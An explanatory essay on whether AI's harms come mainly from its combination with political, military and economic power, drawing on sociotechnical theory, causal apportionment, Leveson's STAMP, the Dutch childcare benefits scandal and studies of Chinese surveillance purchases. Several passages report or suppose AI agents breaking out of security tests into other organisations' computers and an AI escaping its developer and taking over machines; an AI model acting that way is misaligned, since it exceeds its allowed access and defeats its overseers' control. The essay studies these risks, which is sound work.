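# Do the harms of AI come mainly from its combination with political, military and economic power?

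## What does it mean to say that AI is dangerous mainly in combination with power?

Face matching is an everyday use of artificial intelligence (AI). The program turns each photographed face into a list of numbers and reports a match when the distance between two lists is below a threshold its user has chosen. On a family's phone, it gathers pictures of a grandmother into one album, and if it mistakes a cousin for her, someone moves the picture. In a police state, the same program compares faces filmed at a demonstration with the photographs on everyone's identity card, and officers visit the people it matches. Someone matched by mistake may never learn why the officers came, has no court to complain to, and cannot opt out of the identity card register.

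Many scholars and campaigners, and some heads of AI companies, draw a general rule from contrasts like this. Their view, the combination claim, is that AI causes harm mainly when someone combines it with political, military or economic power. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026) gives a version of this view in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about some people using it to oppress and kill others.

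The main rival view is that a sufficiently capable AI system is dangerous whoever holds it, because developers cannot yet make sure that it will pursue the goals they intend or refuse to help a lone attacker do damage that once took a state. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the first problem, called misalignment, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), saying that if people use current methods to build AI far smarter than themselves, it will go catastrophically wrong.

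Power, in roughly the sociologist Max Weber's sense, is the ability to get outcomes despite other people's resistance. Political power works through law and office, as when a ministry stops a benefit. Military power works through force, and economic power through control of resources such as jobs, money or computing capacity. One kind of power can depend on another, since a state's laws are ultimately enforced by its police and soldiers, but an actor can also have one kind without the others. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, observes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that companies like his control large data centres and may influence tens or hundreds of millions of users, yet lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

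Some sociologists, including Michael Mann in *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), add a fourth kind of power, over what people believe. Its absence from the threefold list is a weakness where AI is concerned. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW that he thinks centralised control of AI is the biggest danger because AI will mediate everyone's "information diet". Under the threefold list, such control counts only as a way for governments and companies to use the power they already have.

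The family has a check on power that the demonstrator lacks. A check is anything that lets others refuse, reverse or punish a decision, such as a court, an election, a rival, a strike, or a policeman who will not carry out an order.

### The technology and its setting

The idea that a machine does good or harm as part of a larger arrangement owes much to a study of coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute in London, described British pits that had switched to mechanised "longwall" mining. Previously, a pair of miners, with a helper or two, worked their own short stretch of coal and set their own pace. With coal cutters and conveyors, managers could work one long face instead, and they split the job among forty or fifty men on three shifts, each doing one operation and depending on the shift before. Trist and Bamforth found absenteeism, nervous illness,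 shifts blaming each other and poor output. Trist and other colleagues later studied pits where self-governing teams ran similar machinery with better results. This work produced the term "sociotechnical system", which means a technology together with the people, rules, incentives and organisations through which it has its effects.

Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues brought the lesson to computer science in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They warned against studying software apart from its setting. For example, a developer can adjust a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend until its errors fall evenly across racial groups. The outcome in court may still be unfair, because judges follow the score in some cases and override it in others. They also warned against moving a tool that works in one setting to a different one.

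A face-matching program can produce far more false matches when it moves from a small collection of photographs to a large one. Suppose it wrongly pairs two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. A search through an album of forty relatives will almost never produce a false match, while a search through a register of ten million identity photographs will produce about a hundred. A laboratory test wouldn't show this difference, because the error rate per comparison is the same in both cases.

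This leaves open whether the technology itself is neutral. In *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*, Yossi Mekelberg calls technology socially, morally and ethically neutral, and says that whether it does good or harm depends on inventors and regulators. But Leo XIV (2026) writes in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, that "technology is never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it.

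The political theorist Langdon Winner had gone further than either in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He argued that artefacts can embody political arrangements in two ways. First, a designer may build a social aim into an object. Winner's famous example was the low overpasses that Robert Moses built across the parkways to Long Island's beaches, which kept out buses and with them many poor and Black New Yorkers. Bernward Joerges disputed the story in 1999, partly because the rules of the parkways already excluded buses. Winner's second and stronger thesis was that some technologies require a particular kind of authority. His clearest case was the atomic bomb, because any society that keeps one needs a centralised and rigid chain of command to control it.

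Winner's stronger thesis casts doubt on the word "combination". If AI is neutral, power is separate from it and one can ask what AI would do without power, but if AI resembles the bomb, concentrated power comes with it. The comparison has some merit. The largest models need huge clusters of specialised chips, land, permits and enormous amounts of electricity, as The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) points out, and few organisations can command all of these. But they are needed mostly to make a model. Virtually all the major Chinese developers release theirs as open-weight models, which others can download, modify and run on their own infrastructure, as Wheatley (2026) notes in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*. So Winner's stronger thesis fits the training of the largest systems better than the use of AI in general.

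### Accident, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) divides the risks into accident, misuse and structural risks, a scheme commonly used by people who work on AI policy. Accident risk is the risk that a system causes harm that its makers and users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses a system to do harm on purpose, for instance by making a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic picture, video or recording) to trick people out of their passwords. Structural risk arises from how a technology changes incentives and relations among actors, even if nobody makes a mistake or intends harm.

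They illustrate structural risk with the railways of 1914. On one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so a series of largely defensive decisions ended in a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. Their AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state to track another's submarines and missiles, the second state might fear losing that ability. In a crisis it would then be under pressure to escalate first, and the war that followed might not involve AI.

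Zwetsloot and Dafoe added this third category because people who discuss accidents and misuse tend to consider only the last step in the causal chain. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project, and better vision software would not have removed that pressure.

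The combination claim overlaps with the idea of structural risk but is not identical to it. Some harms that join AI to power are misuse or accidents. A government that hunts dissidents with face matching is misusing it, and a welfare office whose faulty fraud detector cuts off innocent families has had an accident. People and firms with little power can also cause harm. A swindler with a cloned voice commits misuse, and many small firms can push each other into skipping safety tests, which is a structural risk. The scheme of misuse, accident and structural risk sorts harms by how they come about, though analysts disagree about where its boundaries lie. The combination claim is about who runs the system and whether anyone can stop them.

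### Three versions of the claim

People who say that power is the real danger may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The record version is the claim that most of the harm AI has done so far came about through governments, armies and companies. Researchers can test it by collecting cases, though they have to decide how to weigh ten thousand small frauds by individuals against one disastrous government programme. It is also the version that is least informative about the future. For most of AI's history, large organisations held the capable systems, and no system could do much unless people acted on its output. Institutions would therefore appear in nearly every recorded case, whether or not AI is dangerous without them.

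In the causal version of the claim, the harm would have been small without power behind the AI. This can be tested by imagining the same software without the police, the army or the dominant company. Face matching passes the test, because the software cannot arrest anyone by itself. A program that helps an amateur to make a disease, if such a program is possible, fails it, because the amateur could do great harm without any of these institutions. Someone can therefore accept the causal version for surveillance and reject it for biology.

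The priorities version is the claim that money, research and law do the most good when people use them to restrain power. Whether this is true depends on what is likely to happen next, how bad it would be and what anyone can do about it. The past is only part of the evidence, because a kind of harm that has never happened may still be worth preventing. The priorities version could also be true even if the causal version is false. The campaigners in The Progressive accept that AI systems may escape control, and cite agents that broke out of security tests and into the computers of outside organisations. They still direct their effort at companies, because data centres are physical things that voters and local officials can refuse.

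### Who holds it

The best-known short statement of this claim for a general audience is *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), an essay on the website of the teaching and research group fast.ai. They were answering a statement, signed by many leading researchers and executives, that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. They wrote that history suggests the greatest risks come from people who control a technology and use it to accumulate power and wealth. This is the record version of the claim, and from it they drew the priorities version, that the harms already here should be dealt with first. They did not deny that a future system might go rogue, but argued that any harm it might do is far likelier to come earlier, from a "rogue human" with AI's help. This is a good reply to people who worry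 only about autonomous machines, but it supports the combination claim less than it seems to, because a rogue human may have no power to begin with.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, also argues about priorities. They say that attention and money are finite and that a focus on extinction may impair work on known harms, but that the reverse is not true. Their list of real dangers includes mass surveillance and the concentration of wealth and power. It also includes biased models, badly designed systems in critical roles, and people, including ordinary scammers, who use AI to manipulate others. Putting present harms first is a different policy from putting power first, though supporters of the two often sign the same letters.

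Among critics of corporate power, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, argued in *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) that a few companies dominate AI because they control data and computing capacity, and that the law should make companies prove they are not doing harm. Pope Leo XIV takes a similar view. He writes that AI tends to "amplify the power of those who already possess economic resources", in a passage quoted in NHPR's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026). He wants to "disarm" AI by freeing it from military and economic rivalry, with stricter regulation by states and international bodies.

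Libertarians accept much of this picture but blame the state. Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State* argues that the "bad actor" with the worst record is government, which paid for the early research on neural networks and now buys analytic software for surveillance. It allows that companies may win favours from the state, but maintains that the state is in control. It puts its hope in open, decentralised and encrypted AI, which could help citizens read a budget or check an official's claim. Mises Wire and AI Now agree that power is the danger, but disagree about whether public regulation is a check on power or one more way of joining AI to it.

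The executives who took up the theme in 2026 only partly accept the claim. Amodei wrote in January that people should worry about the use of AI to seize power, and "likely substantially more so" than about its use by individuals and small groups. He was most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, which he admitted was somewhat awkward to say given his job. But he also treats bioterrorism by a few people as a major risk. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

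In a post quoted by Scribner (2026) in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named two ways for AI to go very badly: humans lose control of it, or it concentrates enormous power in one person, company or country. A few weeks earlier he had suggested that fear of losing control could lead to such a concentration of power, because frightened people will trade away liberty for safety. Wheatley took the remark as aimed at Amodei. Lazar and his co-authors had made a similar complaint in 2023 about the executives, including Altman, who signed the extinction statement and asked for regulation that would cement their own position.

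## How can one tell whether a harm comes from the technology or from the institution using it?

Most people in this dispute think that more than one cause matters, but they disagree about how much each contributes. The word "mainly" is therefore an important part of the combination claim.

A harm can come "mainly" from the software, or from the ministry or police force that ran it, only if their contributions can be separated and compared. Sometimes this is possible. For example, if a farm and a factory both release nitrates into a river, a chemist can measure the two flows and add them up. But if each cause changes the other's effect, there may be no separate contributions to compare.

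### Dividing a shared harm

In an invented example, welfare offices in some country wrongly take benefits away from families. The harm is the number of families per office each year who never get their benefits back. The offices differ in whether they use AI to look for fraud and in whether they have unchecked power, meaning that no court can overrule them.

| | A court can overrule the office | No court can |
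|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 20 |
| AI | 15 | 100 |

If an agency uses AI and a court reviews its decisions, the software makes many mistakes but the court reverses most of them. If there is neither AI nor a court, nobody corrects the mistakes, but caseworkers can open only so many files, which limits how many mistakes they make. If the agency uses AI and there is no court, the software makes mistakes quickly and nobody corrects them.

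The combination adds 90 to the starting figure of 10. AI alone adds 5 and unchecked power alone adds 10, which leaves 75 that appears only when the two come together. Statisticians call this remainder the interaction. It makes little sense to ask whether the 75 is due mainly to AI or mainly to power. The geneticist Lewontin (2006) made the same argument about heredity and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article. If two men lay bricks for a wall, one can compare their work by counting each man's bricks, but if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't show who did more.

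Lewontin criticized a way of using analysis of variance that could mislead people here too. The technique estimates how much of the variation in a quantity is associated with each of several factors, and its result depends on which cases are studied. Suppose a researcher studies only offices that no court can overrule, and finds 20 victims in those without AI and 100 in those with it. All of the difference is associated with AI. A colleague studies only offices with AI, and finds 15 victims in those a court can overrule and 100 in the rest. Now all of the difference is associated with the courts. Neither has made a mistake. Similarly, the technology will tend to look decisive in a study of one authoritarian country, while institutions will tend to look decisive in a study of one program in many countries.

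A standard method, the Shapley value, can still divide the 75. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share out what the players in a game earn by working together. It averages how much each cause adds when the causes are introduced one at a time, in every possible order. If AI comes first, it adds 5 and unchecked power then adds 85. If power comes first, it adds 10 and AI then adds 80. AI's Shapley value is therefore (5 + 80) / 2 = 42.5 and power's is (10 + 85) / 2 = 47.5, which add up to the 90.

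Power is slightly ahead on these figures, with 53 per cent. But with two causes the method splits the interaction in half, because Shapley required equal shares for players who contribute equally. He chose that rule for fairness, so the even split is not a finding about welfare offices. The result also depends on how many causes one lists. Suppose "unchecked power" consists of two things, a law that lets the office stop payments at once and the lack of a court, and that neither has any effect without the other. The same averaging then gives 30 each to AI, the law and the lack of a court. Power now has 60 of the 90 and AI has 30, although the harm to families is the same.

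A government can't decide what to do from these shares alone. Withdrawing the AI would cut the number of victims from 100 to 20, and setting up a court instead would cut it to 15, so either step would prevent most of the harm. The two reductions, 80 and 85, add up to far more than the 90 cases that could be prevented, because each includes the whole interaction. The same is true of phenylketonuria, an inherited condition in which the body cannot break down a substance found in most protein, and the buildup damages the brain. The damage requires both the faulty gene and an ordinary diet, and doctors change the diet because that is the part they can change.

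So the choice depends on cost and feasibility. A ministry can switch off its own fraud detector in a day, while creating an independent court may take ten years and require a new constitution. But if the software is free to download and dozens of agencies already run it, setting up the court may be easier than removing the software. Taking either step first also reduces the benefit of the other, since a court would save only 10 more families once the AI is gone. Someone could therefore accept that power is more to blame and still reasonably start with the software.

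In a real inquiry, an investigator can observe only one of the four situations, because only one happens. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting the effects of a cause from working backwards to the causes of something that has already occurred. An investigator who works backwards knows the 100 but has to estimate the 10, the 15 and the 20, which are what would have happened in the same office under other conditions.

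### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks instead how control broke down. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, in which a broken part or a person's error sets off the next event. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that this leaves out too much. In her view, a system is safe as long as people, rules and machines together keep it within certain limits, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. An accident happens when their interactions let the system cross one of those limits. She set out this model, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, where she wanted investigators to go beyond assigning blame and to include social and organisational structures.

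One of her examples is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, and gas built up. An automatic device then closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of it, which trapped the gas. The reactor exploded although no safety device had failed. The catalyst's composition had changed since the original tests and nobody had repeated them, even though the new catalyst had led to similar incidents at other Shell plants. Government inspectors had mostly checked that the company had the right documents.

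Leveson sorts the causes of accidents into three levels: the physical events, the conditions that led directly to them, and the reasons those conditions existed, such as pressure to produce or poor reporting of earlier incidents. She expects work on these reasons to help most, because one bad habit in a company can lead to many different accidents.

In STAMP, every controller, human or automatic, uses a model of the process it controls to decide how to act, and updates that model from feedback. If the feedback is wrong, late or missing, the model becomes inaccurate and the controller does the wrong thing.

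The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved such a loop. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded their benefits back, and the government resigned over it in 2021. The controller was a caseworker, and the process was the payment of benefits to families. Computer models of fraud risk picked out files for checking, which supplied part of the caseworker's picture of a family. The caseworker acted by investigating, stopping payments or demanding money back. The family's documents, objections and appeals should have provided feedback that corrected both the caseworker's picture and the data behind the models. In higher loops, managers, the ministry, parliament and the courts were supposed to control the level below them.

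In 2025 Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, applied Leveson's method of hazard analysis to the scandal and found three breakdowns, each of a kind that safety engineers already knew:

- Several divisions of the tax authority entered and changed warnings about people in one central database, each by its own standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had registered a warning or acted on it.
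- The authority kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once someone was on the list, the risk models flagged any signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019 the authority also used data from the list to train and test the models, so its old suspicions shaped its new ones. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.
- Staff at the debt collection centre misread a tick box labelled "1x1". It meant that a case needed further assessment, but they took it for proven fraud and refused those families a personal payment plan.

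Only the monitoring list involved anything like AI. The other two breakdowns came from a shared database and a tick box, and an office using only paper could have made similar mistakes. The list best illustrates the combination claim, because the models multiplied a suspicion that officials had the authority to act on and that the people on the list could not easily remove. Enbergs and his co-authors do not estimate how many families each breakdown hurt, so their analysis cannot show how much smaller the scandal would have been without the models.

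STAMP does help clarify what a check on power is. An appeal court, for example, gives the controller feedback that it has to act on. An unchecked institution may receive plenty of information about its mistakes but lose nothing by ignoring it.

The method works less well where people disagree about what counts as harm. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, by Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, also published in 2025, applies it to the two national agencies that run much of Dutch social security. The researchers found openings for unsafe decisions at three levels: where staff use an algorithm, inside the agency that builds and monitors it, and outside the agency, where politicians write the rules and press for linked databases, which can let an error in one agency's records affect decisions in another. But their list of losses includes both unjustly granted benefits and unjust investigations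 of citizens, and a measure against one can cause the other. Everyone in aviation agrees that aircraft should not crash, whereas Dutch politicians have changed their priorities. They put efficiency and fighting fraud first in the early 2010s, put care for citizens first after the scandal, and have lately returned to efficiency. The researchers found it difficult to state specific safety limits, and they acknowledge that deciding where the system ends depends partly on the analyst's judgement.

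The method can find the causes of losses only after someone has decided whose losses count. This is a serious limitation when assessing the claim that AI's harms come mainly from its combination with power. A government that hunts dissidents may count each one who escapes as a loss, and an analyst who accepts that list of losses could conclude that the government's control loops work very well.

### Trouble with accident, misuse and structure

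Leveson's hazard analysis treats deliberate and unintended harm alike because it looks for any route to a loss. The usual division of AI risks into accident, misuse and structure depends on intentions, and has been criticized for that. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects to sorting existential risks ("x-risks"), such as human extinction, into accidents and misuse. He thinks "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable, which excuses developers who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests someone wanted the disaster, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects instead that somewhat selfish people will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He regards the large majority of existential risk from AI as structural, like climate change.

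Several people who replied understood the word "accident" differently. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as though no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to ask only for more careful developers and to overlook the incentives that make developers careless. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some word for cases where an AI kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on. In his experience, newcomers keep assuming that the danger must be someone doing it on purpose, however often he corrects them. He agreed with Krueger that "accident" and "misuse" are a bad pair of categories, and gave the example of a war in which AI systems on both sides follow their generals' wishes and humanity dies in the crossfire.

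In another reply, which bears directly on the combination claim, Rob Bensinger imagined someone who tries to become dictator with the help of an AI but fails to make it pursue his goals. Bensinger would classify the resulting disaster as an accident, because the man's plans make no difference if he cannot carry them out. A supporter of the combination claim could answer that nobody would have built the AI without his ambition and the resources behind it. The two would be disagreeing about the equivalent of the 75 in the welfare example.

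"Structural" is no easier to use as a category. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone argue that structure is primarily a way of looking at a risk. In their analogy, one can try to prevent avalanches by stopping each person who might set one off, or by looking at how steep the trails are, which may work better because there are so many people to stop. Since one can look at any risk this way, they think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One can ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures, which is close to the question the welfare ministry faced.

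In the discussion under the post, its author added that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three. One could label each case by what it "mostly" came from, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

A commenter there preferred the scale that lawyers use, which runs from intending a harm, to knowing it will happen, to knowing it might happen, to failing to foresee it when one should have, to causing a harm nobody could have expected. The Uber engineers who switched off their car's emergency brake would fall somewhere in the middle, which tells us more than whether the death was an accident. But the scale can't show whether power made a harm worse, because it measures only what people knew and wanted, and someone with little power can be as reckless as a government ministry.

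### What would refute the claim

The argument that power is behind every harm is too easy to win if one chooses definitions that make it true. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing this (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy). Drawing on Leveson and on studies of disasters such as Chernobyl, it makes a good case that safe parts do not guarantee a safe system. One of its examples is a model that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. The developers used past medical costs to measure need. Because Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias.

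Kroll and his co-authors conclude from such cases that we should reject questions about risk "from AI" as such. But their definition of an AI system already includes procurement, incentives, cultural beliefs and political and economic forces. Under that definition, no possible event would count as AI doing harm apart from institutions.

The claim that AI's harms come mainly from its combination with power can also be made to fit any case by broadening what counts as power. When a lone swindler clones a voice, one can say that power was involved because a large company trained the model. When an AI system escapes from its developer and takes over other computers, one can say that the system itself has become powerful, since it can now bring about outcomes despite resistance. Used this way, the claim no longer explains why the harms occur.

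To test whether a harm comes from an institution's power, one has to decide beforehand whose power counts. A reasonable rule is to count the power that the people running the system had before the harm began, and to leave out the company that made the model unless it took part in the harmful use. The presence of a powerful organisation is weak evidence that its power caused the harm. Powerful companies ran the security tests from which AI agents broke out into other organisations' computers, but to judge whether that power mattered, one would have to ask whether the same agents would have stayed inside a small laboratory's test.

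Now that the terms are fixed, we can test the claim against rival claims that might explain the harms better. The figures below are again invented, and the top row repeats the welfare example.

| | Neither | AI alone | Unchecked power alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and power are dangerous together | 10 | 15 | 20 | 100 | 75 |
| AI is dangerous whoever holds it | 10 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 0 |
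| Power is dangerous with or without AI | 10 | 15 | 95 | 100 | 0 |

Harm would seem to come from the technology if a capable AI system did about as much damage under a careful and accountable operator as under a ruthless one, or if people without political office, soldiers or money could use AI to do harm on the scale of a state.

The bottom row is easier to overlook because evidence for it can be mistaken for evidence for the combination claim. An unchecked police force may do nearly as much harm with informers and card indexes as with face matching, in which case AI is not the problem. A report of a terrible government programme that used AI fits both the top row and the bottom one. To tell them apart, one needs to know what the same government did before it had the software, or what a similar government did without it, and even a long list of incidents does not show this. The best evidence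 therefore comes from comparisons in which only one thing changes, such as the same software under different laws, or the same agency before and after it bought the software.

Nobody can make such a comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) suggest dividing each possible route to disaster into steps and looking for separate evidence on each, because evidence for one step does not establish the whole route. They also warn against using a single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors for every case, since different factors matter on different routes.

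To test the claim that AI's harms come mainly from its combination with power, one can check whether each route to harm includes a step that only a powerful institution can take, such as arrest in a police state. For a disease made with AI's help, researchers can test before any epidemic whether amateurs who use AI succeed at harmless versions of the laboratory work that other amateurs fail at. If amateurs could complete every step, including releasing the disease, the claim would be false for that route.

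## Does AI help governments control their own citizens?

A government that wants to control people by watching them has to do four things. It collects data, such as letters, camera footage and tax returns. It links records, so that a face in the footage and a name on a tax return end up in one file. It flags some people, and then it acts on those flags by visiting their homes, stopping their payments or arresting them. For most of history, all four steps took human labour, which limited how many people even a ruthless government could watch.

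East Germany pushed against that limit harder than almost any other state. By 1988 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the Stasi Records Archive. In a country of 16 million people (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008), that was one full-time employee for every 176 people, or one employee or informer for every 57. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk thinks there were far fewer informers, nearer 109,000, which would still make one employee or informer for every 80 people.

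The Stasi's control of the post took a lot of labour, occupying 2,192 officers in October 1989. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's files, officers in postal uniforms worked in hidden rooms in the 15 sorting offices, where they compared envelopes with boards of wanted names and addresses. Couriers took suspicious letters to Stasi buildings, where staff steamed them open, copied them and then resealed or kept them, usually within twelve hours. Staff also kept cards recording who wrote to whom, which they filed by name and completed from the police register of residents. The Stasi had been bringing in machines to open and reseal envelopes since the 1970s, yet the postal control department's staff grew by 41.5 per cent between 1979 and 1983, because opening letters faster gave people more to read. Across the whole ministry, the card indexes held about 41 million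 cards, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *about the archives*.

### The price of a reader

If each of those 16 million people had written 1,000 words a day in messages and posts, as many people now do, reading all of it at 250 words a minute would have taken about 1.07 million hours a day. That would have required 133,000 people reading eight hours a day without a day off, more than the Stasi's entire full-time staff.

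A language model can do the same reading for very little money. Companies price their models by the token, a fragment of a word, and 1,000 words come to roughly 1,300 tokens. With another 200 tokens of instructions per person, the model would read 24 billion tokens a day. In mid-2025, Google's list price for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, was 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written. If the model wrote 20 tokens about each person, the bill would be about $2,500 a day, or $920,000 a year. A model fifty times as expensive would cost $46 million a year.

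Analysing video with AI costs more than analysing text. Gemini's standard setting sampled one frame of video per second and counted each frame as 258 tokens, so an hour of footage cost about 9 cents to process. At that rate, analysing footage from one camera day and night would cost about $800 a year, and from a million cameras about $800 million. Police therefore mostly use narrower programs that only match faces or read number plates and cost far less to run.

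These sums leave out cameras, engineers and, above all, access to the data. The Stasi could read the mail because the ruling party controlled the postal ministry. A government today has to compel a phone company, buy records from a data broker or get round encryption, and AI helps little with the first two. AI doesn't make arrests either. It removes the labour limit mainly at the second and third steps, linking records and flagging people, where officers used to spend their time reading, recognising and comparing.

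Even when AI can flag suspects at little cost, many of the flags can be wrong. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is organising against the government in a population of 16 million, and that a model catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everybody else. It would flag about 1,600 organisers and 160,000 other people. A police force that had to justify its arrests in court could do little with such a list, but a government without such courts could detain everyone on it. That government might not mind the mistakes much, because fear of being wrongly flagged also keeps people quiet.

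Police in Xinjiang, in western China, used a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to flag "suspicious" people. According to an internal bulletin published in *China Cables* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2019), the platform produced 24,412 names in the south of the region in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to "education and training", meaning the camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. But when Human Rights Watch took apart the system's phone app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), it found simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to somebody else. Linked records and unchecked police power seem to have mattered more than clever software. The region also needed many people to act on the flags. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese security policy, counted about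 100,000 security jobs that it advertised in the year to mid-2017.

### What Chinese police bought after protests

We cannot tell from Xinjiang how much AI adds, because so much else changed there at the same time. The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), in which economists studied the whole of China. They went through nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from firms that make facial recognition. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people. The economists compared the purchases with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news reports recorded between 2014 and 2020.

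Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This correlation alone doesn't show that unrest caused the purchases, because a booming city might have both more protests and a richer police force.

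The researchers used the weather to test whether unrest caused the purchases. A thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home on a day when people elsewhere in China are protesting, but it has no obvious connection with what the local police will buy three months later. Purchases also rose after unrest that depended on the weather, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, so the unrest was probably the cause. Bad weather can also hurt local incomes and tax revenue, but allowing for both did not change the result. Weather alone, regardless of protests elsewhere, did not predict purchases.

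Measuring whether the purchases worked is harder. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually favours protest had less effect where the police already owned more of the technology. One standard deviation more facial recognition cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras.

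Cameras alone had no measurable effect, possibly because they recorded more footage than anyone had time to watch, just as the Stasi had more letters than its staff could read. Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and state banks made no clear difference either, so the result probably doesn't come from richer or better-run places buying more technology of every kind. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks.

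One reason for caution is that police purchases of AI, unlike the weather, were not close to random, so places that bought a lot may have differed in some way that nobody measured. The researchers checked two candidates, police hiring and the ambitions of local leaders, and neither explained the result. The estimated reduction of a quarter passes the usual statistical test in some versions of the analysis and only a weaker one in others. The measure of unrest comes from news reports, so censorship could make policing look more effective than it was, although the pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. The researchers don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

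Another limitation follows from Lewontin's point about studying only one kind of case. Every prefecture in the data belongs to the same one-party state, so the study can measure what AI adds to unchecked power, but not how much AI's effects depend on that power being unchecked.

The study did find that state power can improve AI. Two years after winning their first police contract following local unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, including some for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting.

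### Who imports it

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest seller with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Compared with its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell this technology to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American sales showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern.

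Elections became less free and fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of the software during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think a government's decision to tighten control may cause both worse elections and more surveillance, so they do not blame the software. They also report that one of the 21 countries that imported more than the median during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If the six transitions had been spread at random across the 44 countries, the heavy importers would have had one or none about one time in nine.

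Uganda's government used Huawei's facial recognition against people who had joined protests, and it considered connecting the system to the tax and immigration authorities, according to a Quartz article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021).

All this evidence is older than today's AI. The data on Chinese contracts end in 2019 and the data on exports in 2021, before the public had chatbots, and the technology studied is facial recognition. Police who can also use a model to read everyone's messages may gain much more than these studies found. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to allow the US Defense Department roughly this use.

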